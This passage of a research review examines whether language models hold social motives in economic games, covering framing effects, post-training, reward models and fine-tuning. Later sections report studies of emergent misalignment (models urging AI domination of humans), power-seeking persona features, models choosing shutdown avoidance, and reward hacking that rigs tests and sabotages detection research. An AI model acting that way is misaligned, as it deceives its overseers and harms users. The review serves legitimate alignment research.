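An effect of wording does not by itself rule out a motive, since people have motives and wording affects them too. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, calls sensitivity to framing "a pattern familiar from human experiments". People who are generous with money an experimenter has given them may give nothing when they have earned the money, but we do not conclude that their generosity was never real.

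Some changes in wording should affect what a player does even if the player's motives are stable. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes two versions of a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs. One offers the choices "Cooperate" and "Defect", and the other lets players "cooperate fairly" or "exploit the other person for personal gain". A player can infer from the second wording how others will see the choice and what the partner is likely to do.

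In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player's best choice can depend on what they expect the partner to do. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player with a β above 0.4 should cooperate with someone who will cooperate. The same player should defect against someone who will defect, because cooperating would earn nothing and leave the player 5 points behind, for a value of −5α, while defecting is worth 1. Replacing "Cooperate" with "Circle" could therefore reduce cooperation by making the partner's cooperation seem less likely, without any change in motive.

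This could explain some, but probably not all, of the effect that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found. Their models played 50 rounds and could see what the partner had done, so the labels should have mattered less as the game went on.

Researchers can check this by measuring a model's expectations as well as its choices. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) stopped a reasoning model after each sentence of its reasoning in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They measured its estimate of the partner's type and its planned move. The estimate usually settled first. Against a partner that always cooperated, the estimate settled about 40% of the way through the reasoning, and the choice settled only near the end. Once the model had identified such a partner, it usually defected, although the cooperative option was still called "Cooperate".

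The model also defected because it often mistook a tit-for-tat partner for one that always defects. A fair-minded player with the same false belief would have done the same, so these choices alone don't show that the model was selfish or vengeful.

The comparison with people is less helpful when a change carries no information. Listing "Defect" before "Cooperate" reveals nothing about the partner or the stakes, so expectations cannot easily explain a fall of 58 points. Multiplying all the payoffs by a constant should not matter in standard game theory either, yet *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that it changed how models behaved. This is weaker evidence than the effect of order, because people may respond to the size of the stakes. We would also hesitate to say a person had a motive to cooperate if their cooperation depended mostly on the order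 of two words.

### What a result must survive

One game with one wording cannot establish a motive. The table shows what each explanation predicts when researchers change the experiment, assuming the model understands the rules and its expectations about its partner stay the same.

| Change | Motive | Memory of experiments | Reaction to a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use neutral labels | Little change | Little change if the game is still recognisable | Large change |
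| Tell an unfamiliar story with the same payoffs | Little change | Large change | Depends on whether the word remains |
| Make the familiar choice costly | Changes when the cost outweighs the motive | Familiar choice continues | Favoured word still wins |
| Play a different game | Follows the same weights | Follows what people did in that game | No clear prediction |

A result should pass all four tests, and still hold when the options are reordered, before it is called a motive. The behaviour can vary, as long as one set of weights predicts it better than the wording does.

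Prompts often tell models to maximise their points, so a model that follows the payoffs when they change may only be following that instruction. Researchers should leave the instruction out when they want to measure what a model values, and check separately that the model understands the game.

Bin Tareaf proposes a stricter standard, which suits researchers who want to use models in place of human subjects. The lowest level requires a result to appear in one model. The middle level requires it to survive most changes of presentation in at least three families of models, and not to reverse when the payoffs change. The highest level also requires a match with human numbers and signs that the same process produced both. In the study, only the formation of shared names reached the middle level, and nothing reached the highest. Showing that a model has a motive requires less, since one model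 could have a stable motive that other models and people lack.

By the standard in the table, the larger Claude models' cooperation in the last round of a repeated game is the best candidate so far for a motive. Affonso's prompts labelled the options with letters, so a preference for the word "cooperate" is unlikely to explain it. De Melo and colleagues found the same behaviour with a different set-up, and it depended on how the partner had played. Memory could still explain the cooperation, because tit-for-tat is so well known. Playing the same game under an unfamiliar story would help test for this.

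## The same models before and after post-training

Almost every model in the experiments so far had been post-trained, so its behaviour could have come from human text or from post-training. Some developers of open models publish copies from successive stages of training, which lets researchers give the same game to a base model and to the assistants made from it.

In the largest comparison of training stages, small models cooperated less in repeated games after post-training, although people often credit training on human preferences with making models cooperative. Much of the base models' cooperation looks more like a fixed habit than goodwill, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that base models are kinder.

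### Seven families at three stages

*CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, October 2026) compared seven families of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. From each family, it used the base model, the version trained to imitate demonstrations, and the version that developers then optimised for preferences or other rewards.

In their donation game, three players start each round with 2 points and decide whether to pay to help the other two. In one version, a donor pays 0.6 points and each of the others gains 0.6. If everyone donates, each player finishes with 2.6 points, compared with 2 if nobody does. But a player who doesn't donate while the others do finishes with 3.2.

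Copies of the same model played each other for 200 rounds. The prompt showed the last 2 or 40 rounds, gave a 99% chance of another round, and set long-run points as the goal. The table shows how often the models cooperated when they could see 40 rounds, averaged over the seven families and the different payoffs.

| Game | Base | After imitation | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
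| Donation game | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Public goods game | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Shared resource (cooperating means taking less) | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Volunteer's dilemma (one player must pay for a benefit to all) | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance game (a project pays only if enough players join) | 87% | 76% | 78% |

Both post-trained versions cooperated less than the base models in a trust game, too. In the donation and public goods games, where each contribution adds to the group's total, the post-trained models also earned less on average.

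Showing the models more history widened the gap. Across six games, going from 2 to 40 visible rounds lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after imitation training and 11 points after the later training. *The Memory Curse* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, named this kind of decline. Imitation training accounts for about 7 of the 10 points that post-training adds to the decline, so preference training cannot be the main cause. InternLM2 was the only family in which cooperation fell more in the base model than in the post-trained versions, by nearly 8 points compared with less than 3.

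Liu and colleagues suggest that the decline may reinforce itself. When one copy defects, the others withdraw, and if none readily starts cooperating again, the record fills up with defections. This would look like negative reciprocity with little forgiveness.

They tested part of this idea by asking post-trained models for a single decision in a public goods game, with the record of earlier play either shown or hidden. Some prompts said this was the final round, in which case a selfish player should ignore the record. Yet showing the record lowered contributions by 16 points after imitation training and by 12 after the later training. The models may have been retaliating or continuing the pattern in the prompt. The size of the effect varied greatly between model families. The test did not include base models, so it can't show whether post-training created the response.

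### Are base models kinder?

If the base models donated out of concern for the other players, they should have donated more when donations did more good. Suppose a player values a point that goes to someone else at w of its own points. A donation costs c and gives the other two players R·c between them, so it is worthwhile when

w·R·c > c, which is to say when w > 1/R.

Liu and colleagues varied the return, R, from 2.4 down to 1.1, which raises the threshold for w from 0.42 to 0.91. A moderately kind player would donate at the high return but not at the low one. A selfish player who hoped to receive donations back would have less reason to donate as R fell. The base models donated 54.3% of the time at both ends of the range.

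The base models also differed from one another, which the average does not show. The table gives each family's cooperation rates with 40 visible rounds at the base stage, after imitation (I), and after preference or reward training (P).

| Family | Donation: base | I | P | Public goods: base | I | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 10% | 5% | 100% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeekMath | 96% | 9% | 4% | 99% | 36% | 4% |
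| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | 89% | 14% | 6% | 98% | 38% | 30% |
| Mistral / Zephyr | 48% | 27% | 15% | 48% | 54% | 89% |
| InternLM2 | 42% | 31% | 35% | 37% | 39% | 46% |
| OLMo 3 | 2% | 0% | 1% | 10% | 7% | 13% |
| Qwen3 / Nemotron | 1% | 4% | 3% | 16% | 53% | 41% |

In the donation game, three base models nearly always donated, two almost never did, and two donated about half the time, which random choice would also produce. InternLM2's base model cooperated 35% to 46% of the time in all five games in the earlier table, whatever the payoffs. It probably either did not understand the games or did not base its choices on the rules.

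Behaviour in the volunteer's dilemma suggests that the three base models that nearly always donated were not doing so out of generosity. In this game, one volunteer is enough to give everyone the benefit, and each extra volunteer bears the cost without helping anyone. The three models volunteered at least 96% of the time, even when volunteering cost seven eighths of the benefit. Since they were playing copies of themselves, nearly every round had two volunteers too many. The prompt showed them this, and a kind player would have stopped or taken turns.

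Results from another game, the traveller's dilemma, support the same conclusion. Two players each claim a sum of money. If the claims differ, both players receive the lower one, with a bonus for whoever made it and a penalty for the other. Cooperating means claiming a lot. SmolLM2's base model, which donated almost every time, claimed only about 4% of the way up the allowed range, close to the most selfish choice. On average, the base models claimed 40% of the way up, compared with 67% after imitation training and 62% after the later training. A general concern for other players could not easily produce both high donations and low claims, but a habit of choosing a particular label or position in a list could, depending on how the prompt listed the options.

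On average, post-training made models more sensitive to payoffs. When the return to each player from a contributed point in the public goods game fell from 0.8 to 0.4, contributions fell by 3 percentage points in the base models, 10 after imitation training and 11 after the later training. The apparent loss of kindness after post-training may therefore be partly due to models taking more account of the rules. Some base models do respond to payoffs, however. OLMo 3's base model volunteered 83% of the time when volunteering cost little and 30% when it cost a lot, a much steeper fall than in its post-trained versions.

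In the public goods game, the final version cooperated more than the base model in four of the seven families. The average cooperation rate still fell, because the other three base models had started at nearly 100%. A similar tendency may explain why the base Llama 3 8B strongly prefers the word "Cooperate". Lekeas and Stamatopoulos think instruction tuning restrains this preference.

### What base models know about people

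A base model that plays oddly may still have learned a lot about how people play. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this by having models predict 10,050 decisions people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-player games. They compared 120 open base models with their post-trained counterparts. For each decision, they gave the model the rules and the history so far, then measured the probability it assigned to each of the person's options.

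The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Base models still won about five times as often when both models received identical text, so the prompt format does not explain their advantage. But in one-shot games with two options per player, the post-trained model won 57 of 71 comparisons. The advantage also shifted during the longer games. In bargaining, post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round, but base models won 82 to 4 after that.

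Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training shifts models from what people do towards what people approve of or what theory recommends. In the one-shot games, people's choices were fairly close to the game-theoretic solution, and so were the post-trained models' predictions. In a long game, people retaliate, bluff and hold grudges, and base models seem to retain more information about this behaviour. We would expect this if models learn reciprocity and revenge in pre-training as patterns of human behaviour.

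A model can predict revenge without being vengeful. The difference between predicting a motive and acting on it is smaller for a base model than for an assistant, because a base model's move in a game is just its continuation of the text. If the prompt reads like a record of human play, a good predictor should play much as people do. The base models in *CoopShift* did not play this way. People contribute about 38% in public goods games, whereas three of the base models contributed almost every time. The prompts probably failed to draw on what the models had learned about people, since changes in prompt format can easily disrupt base models. When Shapira and colleagues removed the structured ending from their prompts, the probability that base models gave to any valid decision fell from about 90% to below 10%.

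In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss across psychology experiments in general. They measured how well models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families predicted nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 people. The base model predicted responses better than its post-trained counterpart in almost every comparison. The average losses were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but the loss grew from 0.02 in instruction-tuned Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Most of the experiments did not involve sharing or punishment, and the largest losses were in reasoning and language tasks.

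Post-trained models give less varied answers than people do, but this does not fully explain why they predict people less accurately, because they also became worse at picking people's most likely response. This loss is not inevitable, since training a model on human choices made it better at predicting people in experiments it had not seen. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality and questionnaire answers hardly improved its predictions, so there is reason to be cautious about studies that give a model a person's traits and expect it to choose as that person would.

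### Does preference training make models cooperative?

The common claim has some support. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, GPT-4o cooperated 96% of the time in a one-shot public goods game. Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback emphasised the cooperative responses among the many kinds in its training text, but this is a guess because they did not test a base model. *CoopShift* is more direct because it compares the imitation-trained version with the later one. The table shows how many percentage points of cooperation the later training added.

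| Game | One-shot | 200 rounds, 40 visible |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | +8.6 | −0.8 |
| Shared resource | +3.5 | −7.1 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | +2.7 | −7.3 |
| Assurance game | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| Donation game | −1.7 | −4.2 |

In three games, post-training made models more cooperative when they played once but less cooperative in repeated play. Model families differed widely, and the volunteer's dilemma was the only game in which the change looked worse in repeated play than in single play for all seven. The pattern still suggests how the common claim could hold for single answers but not for long interactions. People who compare answers for preference training usually judge one reply at a time. A generous reply looks good to them, but they don't see how the model would treat a partner who failed to cooperate 30 rounds earlier.

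Nemotron, a model family from Nvidia, can be examined more closely because seven stages of its training are public. The table gives its average cooperation in five games. The last column shows how many percentage points cooperation fell as the payoffs made cooperating less attractive, with 40 rounds visible.

| Stage, in order | One-shot | 40 visible rounds | Response to payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
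| Base | 55% | 46% | 5 |
| Imitation | 40% | 45% | 12 |
| Human preferences | 56% | 39% | 13 |
| Following instructions | 67% | 53% | 1 |
| Mathematics | 66% | 54% | 7 |
| Programming | 61% | 53% | 13 |
| Software repair | 62% | 52% | 13 |

Training on human preferences raised one-shot cooperation by 16 points and lowered cooperation in repeated play by 7. The next stage, which rewarded the model for obeying explicit instructions, raised both, though teaching cooperation was not its goal. The model also almost stopped responding to the payoffs, so this stage probably did not give it more concern for the other players.

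Later training on mathematics and programming rewarded correct results, yet cooperation hardly fell. This is only weak evidence against the idea that rewarding success makes a model selfish in general, because those tasks involved no other players to exploit.

### Values inherited by the reward model

Preference training often uses a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of a human judge. Developers usually build it from a language model and train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. It is meant to represent human preferences, but it also starts with whatever it learned in pre-training.

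In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (January 2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues examined ten leading open reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every item in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the scores for words associated with agency, such as "freedom" and "success", with those for words associated with communion, such as "love" and "family".

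The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models, which ranked communion words higher. The difference was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. It appeared even between two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preferences. The highest-scoring answers were variations of "Freedom" for the Llama model and "Love" for the Gemma model. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original base models gave to these words.

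Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical settings to test whether more preference data would remove the difference. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank during the first third of training but then persisted. The two models became similar only with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and a Qwen-based reward model still differed from both after 100,000. Another research group's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that group's training method may preserve more of the original model.

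A standard formula for preference training shows why this matters. If p_old(y) is the probability of answer y before training and r(y) its reward, the ideal result of training is

p_new(y) = p_old(y)·exp(β·r(y)) / Z,

where β sets how strongly rewards count and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, the second answer scores one point higher, and β is 1. The odds change from 4 to 1 into 4 to 2.7, so the model still gives the first answer about 60% of the time. Pre-training affects the result through p_old, and if the reward model has inherited values of its own, pre-training affects r as well.

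These findings support one part of the persona-inheritance account, that pre-training leaves traces that ordinary post-training does not erase. But a preference for the word "freedom" is weak evidence of a social motive. Agency in this sense includes skill and independence, and need not involve control over others. Words about authority are closer to dominance. The Llama-based models ranked these words higher than the Gemma-based models did, but they did so both when asked for the best thing ever and when asked for the worst, so this doesn't show that they value authority. Nobody has yet shown that a policy trained with the Llama-based reward models shares less or competes more than one trained with the Gemma-based models.

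### Does reasoning make models selfish?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* takes its title from an experiment in which people who decided quickly in a public goods game gave more than people who took their time. Li and Shirado looked for the same pattern in language models. GPT-4o's contribution rate was 96% when it answered directly and 33% when it first wrote 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced cooperation by about 58%.

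They also compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers, with 100 trials per game.

| Ordinary → reasoning model | Share given as dictator | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
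| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

The results for punishment were mixed. When another player had taken points from a third, GPT-4o gave up points to punish 98% of the time and o1 59% of the time. Gemini's rate fell from 100% to 81%, but DeepSeek's rose from 95% to 100%. DeepSeek-R1 would accept no less than 22% in the ultimatum game, compared with 10% for V3. OpenAI's reasoning model seems to have put more weight on its own points and less on enforcing norms, while DeepSeek's became less generous but more demanding.

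In ten-round public goods games, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less. GPT-4o then cut its contributions and o1 raised its own somewhat, but the group did worse overall.

It is less clear that reasoning was the cause, because reasoning models also differ from their predecessors in training. Only the Claude row of the table compares the same model with and without extended thinking, and its cooperation fell by just 4 to 6 points. The GPT-4o experiment also used the same model throughout, but the steps it worked through were not neutral. In one example, the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", which would push almost any player towards keeping the money.

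*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on four social dilemmas. All six always defected when they played a game only once, whether or not they reasoned first. The researchers had told the models to pursue selfish goals, so some of this defection was probably obedience. The models cooperated much more when players could sign contracts about payments or hand their decisions to a mediator. They also cooperated when they played repeatedly with the same partner, but much less when their partners kept changing. Most of the reasons they gave involved their own payoffs.

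In repeated games, cooperation did not generally collapse in the 2026 reasoning models. de Melo and colleagues found that Claude cooperated about 57% of the time in both the older and the newer generation, while OpenAI's model rose from 43% to 54%. Even when the researchers reduced the newer models' thinking, these models understood a simple game better than the older ones, so training probably improved their understanding too. It is therefore hard to attribute any change to reasoning alone. Affonso switched reasoning on and off within two models and found almost no effect on cooperation.

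Reasoning therefore probably helps a model notice that defecting earns more in a one-shot game and that cooperating can earn more in a repeated one. Whether it then defects depends on its goal, which can come from post-training or from the prompt.

### From small open models to frontier models

The pattern in *CoopShift* may not hold for larger models. In *The Memory Curse*, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, with reasoning switched off, cooperated essentially every time in the prisoner's dilemma, whether they saw no earlier rounds or 80. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, cooperated 99% of the time with one visible round and 25% of the time with 80. But Llama 3.3 70B cooperated only a fifth of the time in Affonso's games, which used different rules, partners and prompts. One model's cooperation rate can evidently differ more between two experiments than the average rate differed between stages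 of training.

The most capable models also differ from one another. The gap in cooperation between Anthropic's larger models and OpenAI's small GPT-5 models is larger than the average drop from base to final version in any of the *CoopShift* games. Post-training may be responsible, but outside researchers cannot check because the companies do not release the base models. The companies could run the comparison themselves, but they would need to include games like the volunteer's dilemma, in which a model that always picks the cooperative option stops helping anyone.

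## Experiments that change the training data or reward

Each stage of a developer's training changes the data, rewards and settings at once, so comparing stages cannot show which change affected a model's behaviour. Researchers can learn more about causes by changing one of these and keeping the rest the same. Such experiments show that training on a few thousand examples of bad work can bring out a domineering character that the model could already portray, and that stories about AI in the training text affect what a model says an AI would do. They have not shown that either kind of training makes a model want control for its own sake.

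### Teaching a model to be selfish or moral

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried to give GPT-4o two different motives by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. One copy learned to care only about its own points. The other learned the preferences of *homo moralis*, a character from economic theory who also asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. This player values a strategy at

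(1 − κ)·(own payoff against the partner's expected play) + κ·(own payoff if the partner used the same strategy).

The researchers set κ to 0.5 for the moral copy, while a selfish player has a κ of 0. Suppose two players choose simultaneously and one is sure the other will cooperate. Mutual cooperation gives each player 65, mutual defection gives each 25, and a lone defector gets 80. A selfish player would defect to get 80. A moral player would value defecting at 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 25 = 52.5 and cooperating at 65, so it would cooperate.

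The researchers trained each copy on 400 examples, all of them prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Each example listed the payoffs, worked through the calculation and gave the best strategy. The researchers then had both copies play this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game, and estimated the weights that best fitted their choices. In the table, α and β are the weights on earning less and earning more than the other player, as in Fehr and Schmidt's formula.

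| Player | α | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Selfish copy (target: 0, 0, 0) | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Moral copy (target: 0, 0, 0.5) | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Most of the weights moved towards their targets, but the selfish copy's κ moved away from zero, and its β ended up about the same as people's.

The selfish copy learned only part of its role. When the first player had cooperated, the original GPT-4o cooperated in return 98% of the time, and the selfish copy never did. But when the selfish copy moved first, it always cooperated, even when its stated expectations made this a mistake. In one game, it expected about half of its partners to cooperate whatever it did, which made cooperating worth about 27 points and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues think the copy picked up this habit because cooperating first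 was the right answer in many of the training examples.

The selfish motive carried over poorly to the other two games. In the trust game, a selfish trustee always keeps the larger share, but the selfish copy gave money back 55% of the time, and did so more often when keeping the money was worth 90 points (77% on average) than when it was worth 80 (33%). In the ultimatum game, training for selfishness made the model more likely to give up points by refusing an unfair offer. Refusing left each player with 10 points, yet the selfish copy always refused an offer of 15 and accepted an offer of 20 only 14% of the time. Before the training, GPT-4o had accepted these offers 54% and 96% of the time.

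The moral copy also departed from its formula. As a proposer, *homo moralis* should offer an unequal split, and as a responder it should accept anything. The moral copy always offered an equal split and accepted unequal ones only 49% of the time. In another test, two copies of a model played rival firms that set prices for 300 rounds. Purely selfish firms would charge 1.47 and a monopolist 1.93. A player who asks what would happen if both firms charged the same price should charge more than a selfish one, because both firms earn more when both charge more. But the moral copies charged less than the selfish copies, and often less than 1.47 when the prompt encouraged competition. Each prompt was run only three times, but the low prices look more like an everyday idea of fair business than like the formula.

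Something similar may have happened to the selfish copy. The researchers asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing it would be to buy a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. Its average answer was 88 when the other passenger was a coworker and 20 when the other passenger was a family member. The copy would die in both scenarios, and its training formula gave no weight to relatives, but a self-interested person might still favour family. These results suggest that the examples made GPT-4o act more like a familiar type of person as well as teaching it a calculation, although two fine-tuned copies of one model are limited evidence.

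### Rewards for moral play

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma using rewards instead of worked examples. One reward, which they call utilitarian, was the total number of points both players earned. Another, based on duty, penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. Some of the learned behaviour carried over to four other two-player games. However, the utilitarian model tended to cooperate more than its goal required. Swapping the labels of the actions also changed how the models behaved, so they had apparently learned something about the labels as well as the outcomes.

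*MoralReason* (2025) objects that these test games are too similar to the training game to reveal much about whether a model has learned a general moral outlook. *Pedagogical Games* describes a harder test, which used interactive environments unrelated to the training games. Training a model only on numerical games with no moral language reduced harmful actions in those environments by up to 35%. This worked with repeated public goods games but not with two-player games of reciprocity, and only when the environment was neither too simple nor too complex for the model. The prisoner's dilemma may therefore be a poor game for teaching a general motive.

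If restraint can spread from a game to unrelated tasks, greed or a desire for control might spread too. None of these experiments gave the models a chance to control anyone, so they did not test whether a desire for control spreads.

### From insecure code to talk of domination

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley et al. fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. To the researchers' surprise, it also began to say that AIs should enslave humans, to praise Nazi ideology and to give dangerous advice in answer to harmless questions. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers 20% of the time on a set of selected questions,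 compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same kind of training.

In the most informative control, the insecure code stayed the same, but the user asked for code with security flaws, for example to teach a class about them. A model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, so learning to write insecure code cannot have been enough to cause the effect. The changed request meant that the assistant was helping the user rather than deceiving them, so the same code implied something different about the assistant's character. We would expect this result if, according to the persona selection model, each training example is evidence about the character the model is meant to play.

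Training a model to comply with harmful requests did not produce the same effect either. The resulting model helps users do harm, but it does not start talking about enslaving people. The effect also does not depend on ordinary post-training. Betley and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the same insecure code, and it also gave misaligned answers at a high rate, while training on secure code did not have this effect. The exact rates are uncertain because this base model answered every question in code, and Betley and colleagues note that a script displaying the message "join my cult" is both insecure code and a misaligned answer.

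The talk of domination looks more like a character trait than a plan. Telling a bored user that AIs should rule the world does nothing to help an AI rule it, and a system that wanted power for some further purpose would have good reason to keep quiet. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. This favours the persona-inheritance account. But in one question they asked the model what it would do as ruler of the world, which invites an answer about ruling. Such an answer does not show that the model would take control if it could.

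### The characters that training brings out

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of this misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into 2.1 million features, and picked out 1,000 that had become more active after training on bad code or bad advice. They then strengthened these features one at a time in the original model to see which made it misaligned.

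The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and weakening it in a misaligned model suppressed the misalignment. Several of the other strong features are active on sarcasm, satirical bad advice or fan fiction. The toxic persona also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the model had given any misaligned answers in the tests.

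o3-mini also became broadly misaligned when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward it for wrong answers. A reward is only a score and contains no malicious text for a model to copy, so the broader misalignment probably came from something the model had already learned. In their written reasoning, some of the models trained this way described themselves as having a "bad boy persona".

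The type of bad training data affected which kinds of misaligned behavior appeared. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Wang and colleagues did not count a wish for more power as misalignment unless it was malicious or illegal, so their overall scores do not measure power-seeking. Training on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to remove almost all the misaligned answers from a model previously trained on insecure code.

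Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to trace persona features in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families back to human writing. Of 126 features that looked relevant, 25 made a model misaligned when the researchers strengthened them. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with 35% after training on bad advice. Strengthening another, in Gemma 2 9B, led to statements such as "One world, one people, all worshipping me". Most of the features that caused misalignment involved the pursuit of power and control.

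The researchers ran a million web documents through the models to find out what kind of text these features respond to. The documents that activated the features most included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and abuse, and sarcastic political blogs. This is roughly what the persona-inheritance account predicts, but it is only a correlation, because the researchers did not have the models' training text and did not test whether removing such documents would prevent the features from forming.

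Fine-tuning on the documents themselves mostly made the models incoherent and did not reliably make them misaligned. But GPT-4o mini also wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, and training on 1,000 of these pairs made Gemma 3 give misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on randomly chosen documents. The dark content therefore mattered, but so did either presenting it as an assistant's reply or having a model write it. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the pairs may attach a character from pre-training to the role of assistant without teaching the model anything new. If so, training on stories about villains would make an assistant act like a villain only if later training also connected the villain with the assistant.

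Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, brought out a dark character more directly by fine-tuning leading models on as few as 36 personality questionnaire items chosen to induce narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism. The models' behaviour also changed on tests beyond the questionnaires, in ways that resembled people with these traits. The persona-inheritance account, unlike its rival, predicts that several traits should arrive together. However, the training described the desired character quite openly, so the experiment shows that a model can easily take on such a character, but not that it would do so by accident.

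Lulla and colleagues also had people play FlipIt, a game in which two players compete for control of shared resources and spend points each time they try to take them. Control earns points, so spending points to get it is not a sign of dominance-seeking.

### Stories about AI in pre-training text

Fine-tuning can only select from what a model has already learned. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed what a model learns before fine-tuning. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One version used ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most documents about AI, along with unflattering mentions of fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and chose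 badly in one version and well in the other. The invented documents included news reports, research papers and science fiction.

The researchers then described situations to the models, told them that they were AI assistants and asked them to choose between two actions. The misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, was always one that would help with many goals. One set of questions came from articles and similar sources, and another came from textbooks. The invented documents covered only the situations in the first set. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

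| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI content removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had a very large effect, including on questions whose situations they did not cover. The bad stories had a small effect on the first set of questions and none on the second. Ordinary web text may already contain so many stories about dangerous AI that adding more makes little difference. The figures of 45% and 51% are also close to the 50% that random choice would produce, so the ordinary model may have had no strong tendency to choose the misaligned action for the bad stories to reinforce.

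All four models then went through the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then on 270,000 comparisons between answers. The benefit of the good stories survived. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The harm from the bad stories disappeared, and the model trained on them chose the misaligned action less often after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early on may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

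Under the instrumental-convergence account, stories like these should matter little if a system's goals and abilities stay the same. The models' abilities stayed about the same, with average scores on standard tests falling by at most 4 percentage points. But a base model this small may not have any goal that shutdown would threaten. When it answers one of these questions, it is predicting what an AI assistant would do, and it learned from the stories what AI assistants do. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that training text shapes the character a model expects an AI to have, but much weaker evidence about what a capable system would do to pursue its own goal.

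Adding the stories only in the last 10% of base-model training produced most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to an existing base model without retraining it from scratch.

### When cheating earns the reward

Researchers add insecure code and invented stories to training data on purpose, but reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is checked, happens in ordinary training. Anthropic researchers studied it in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. They first taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making the tests report success without solving the problem. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks that allowed this cheating. Once the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to help malicious users and to sabotage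 research meant to detect cheating.

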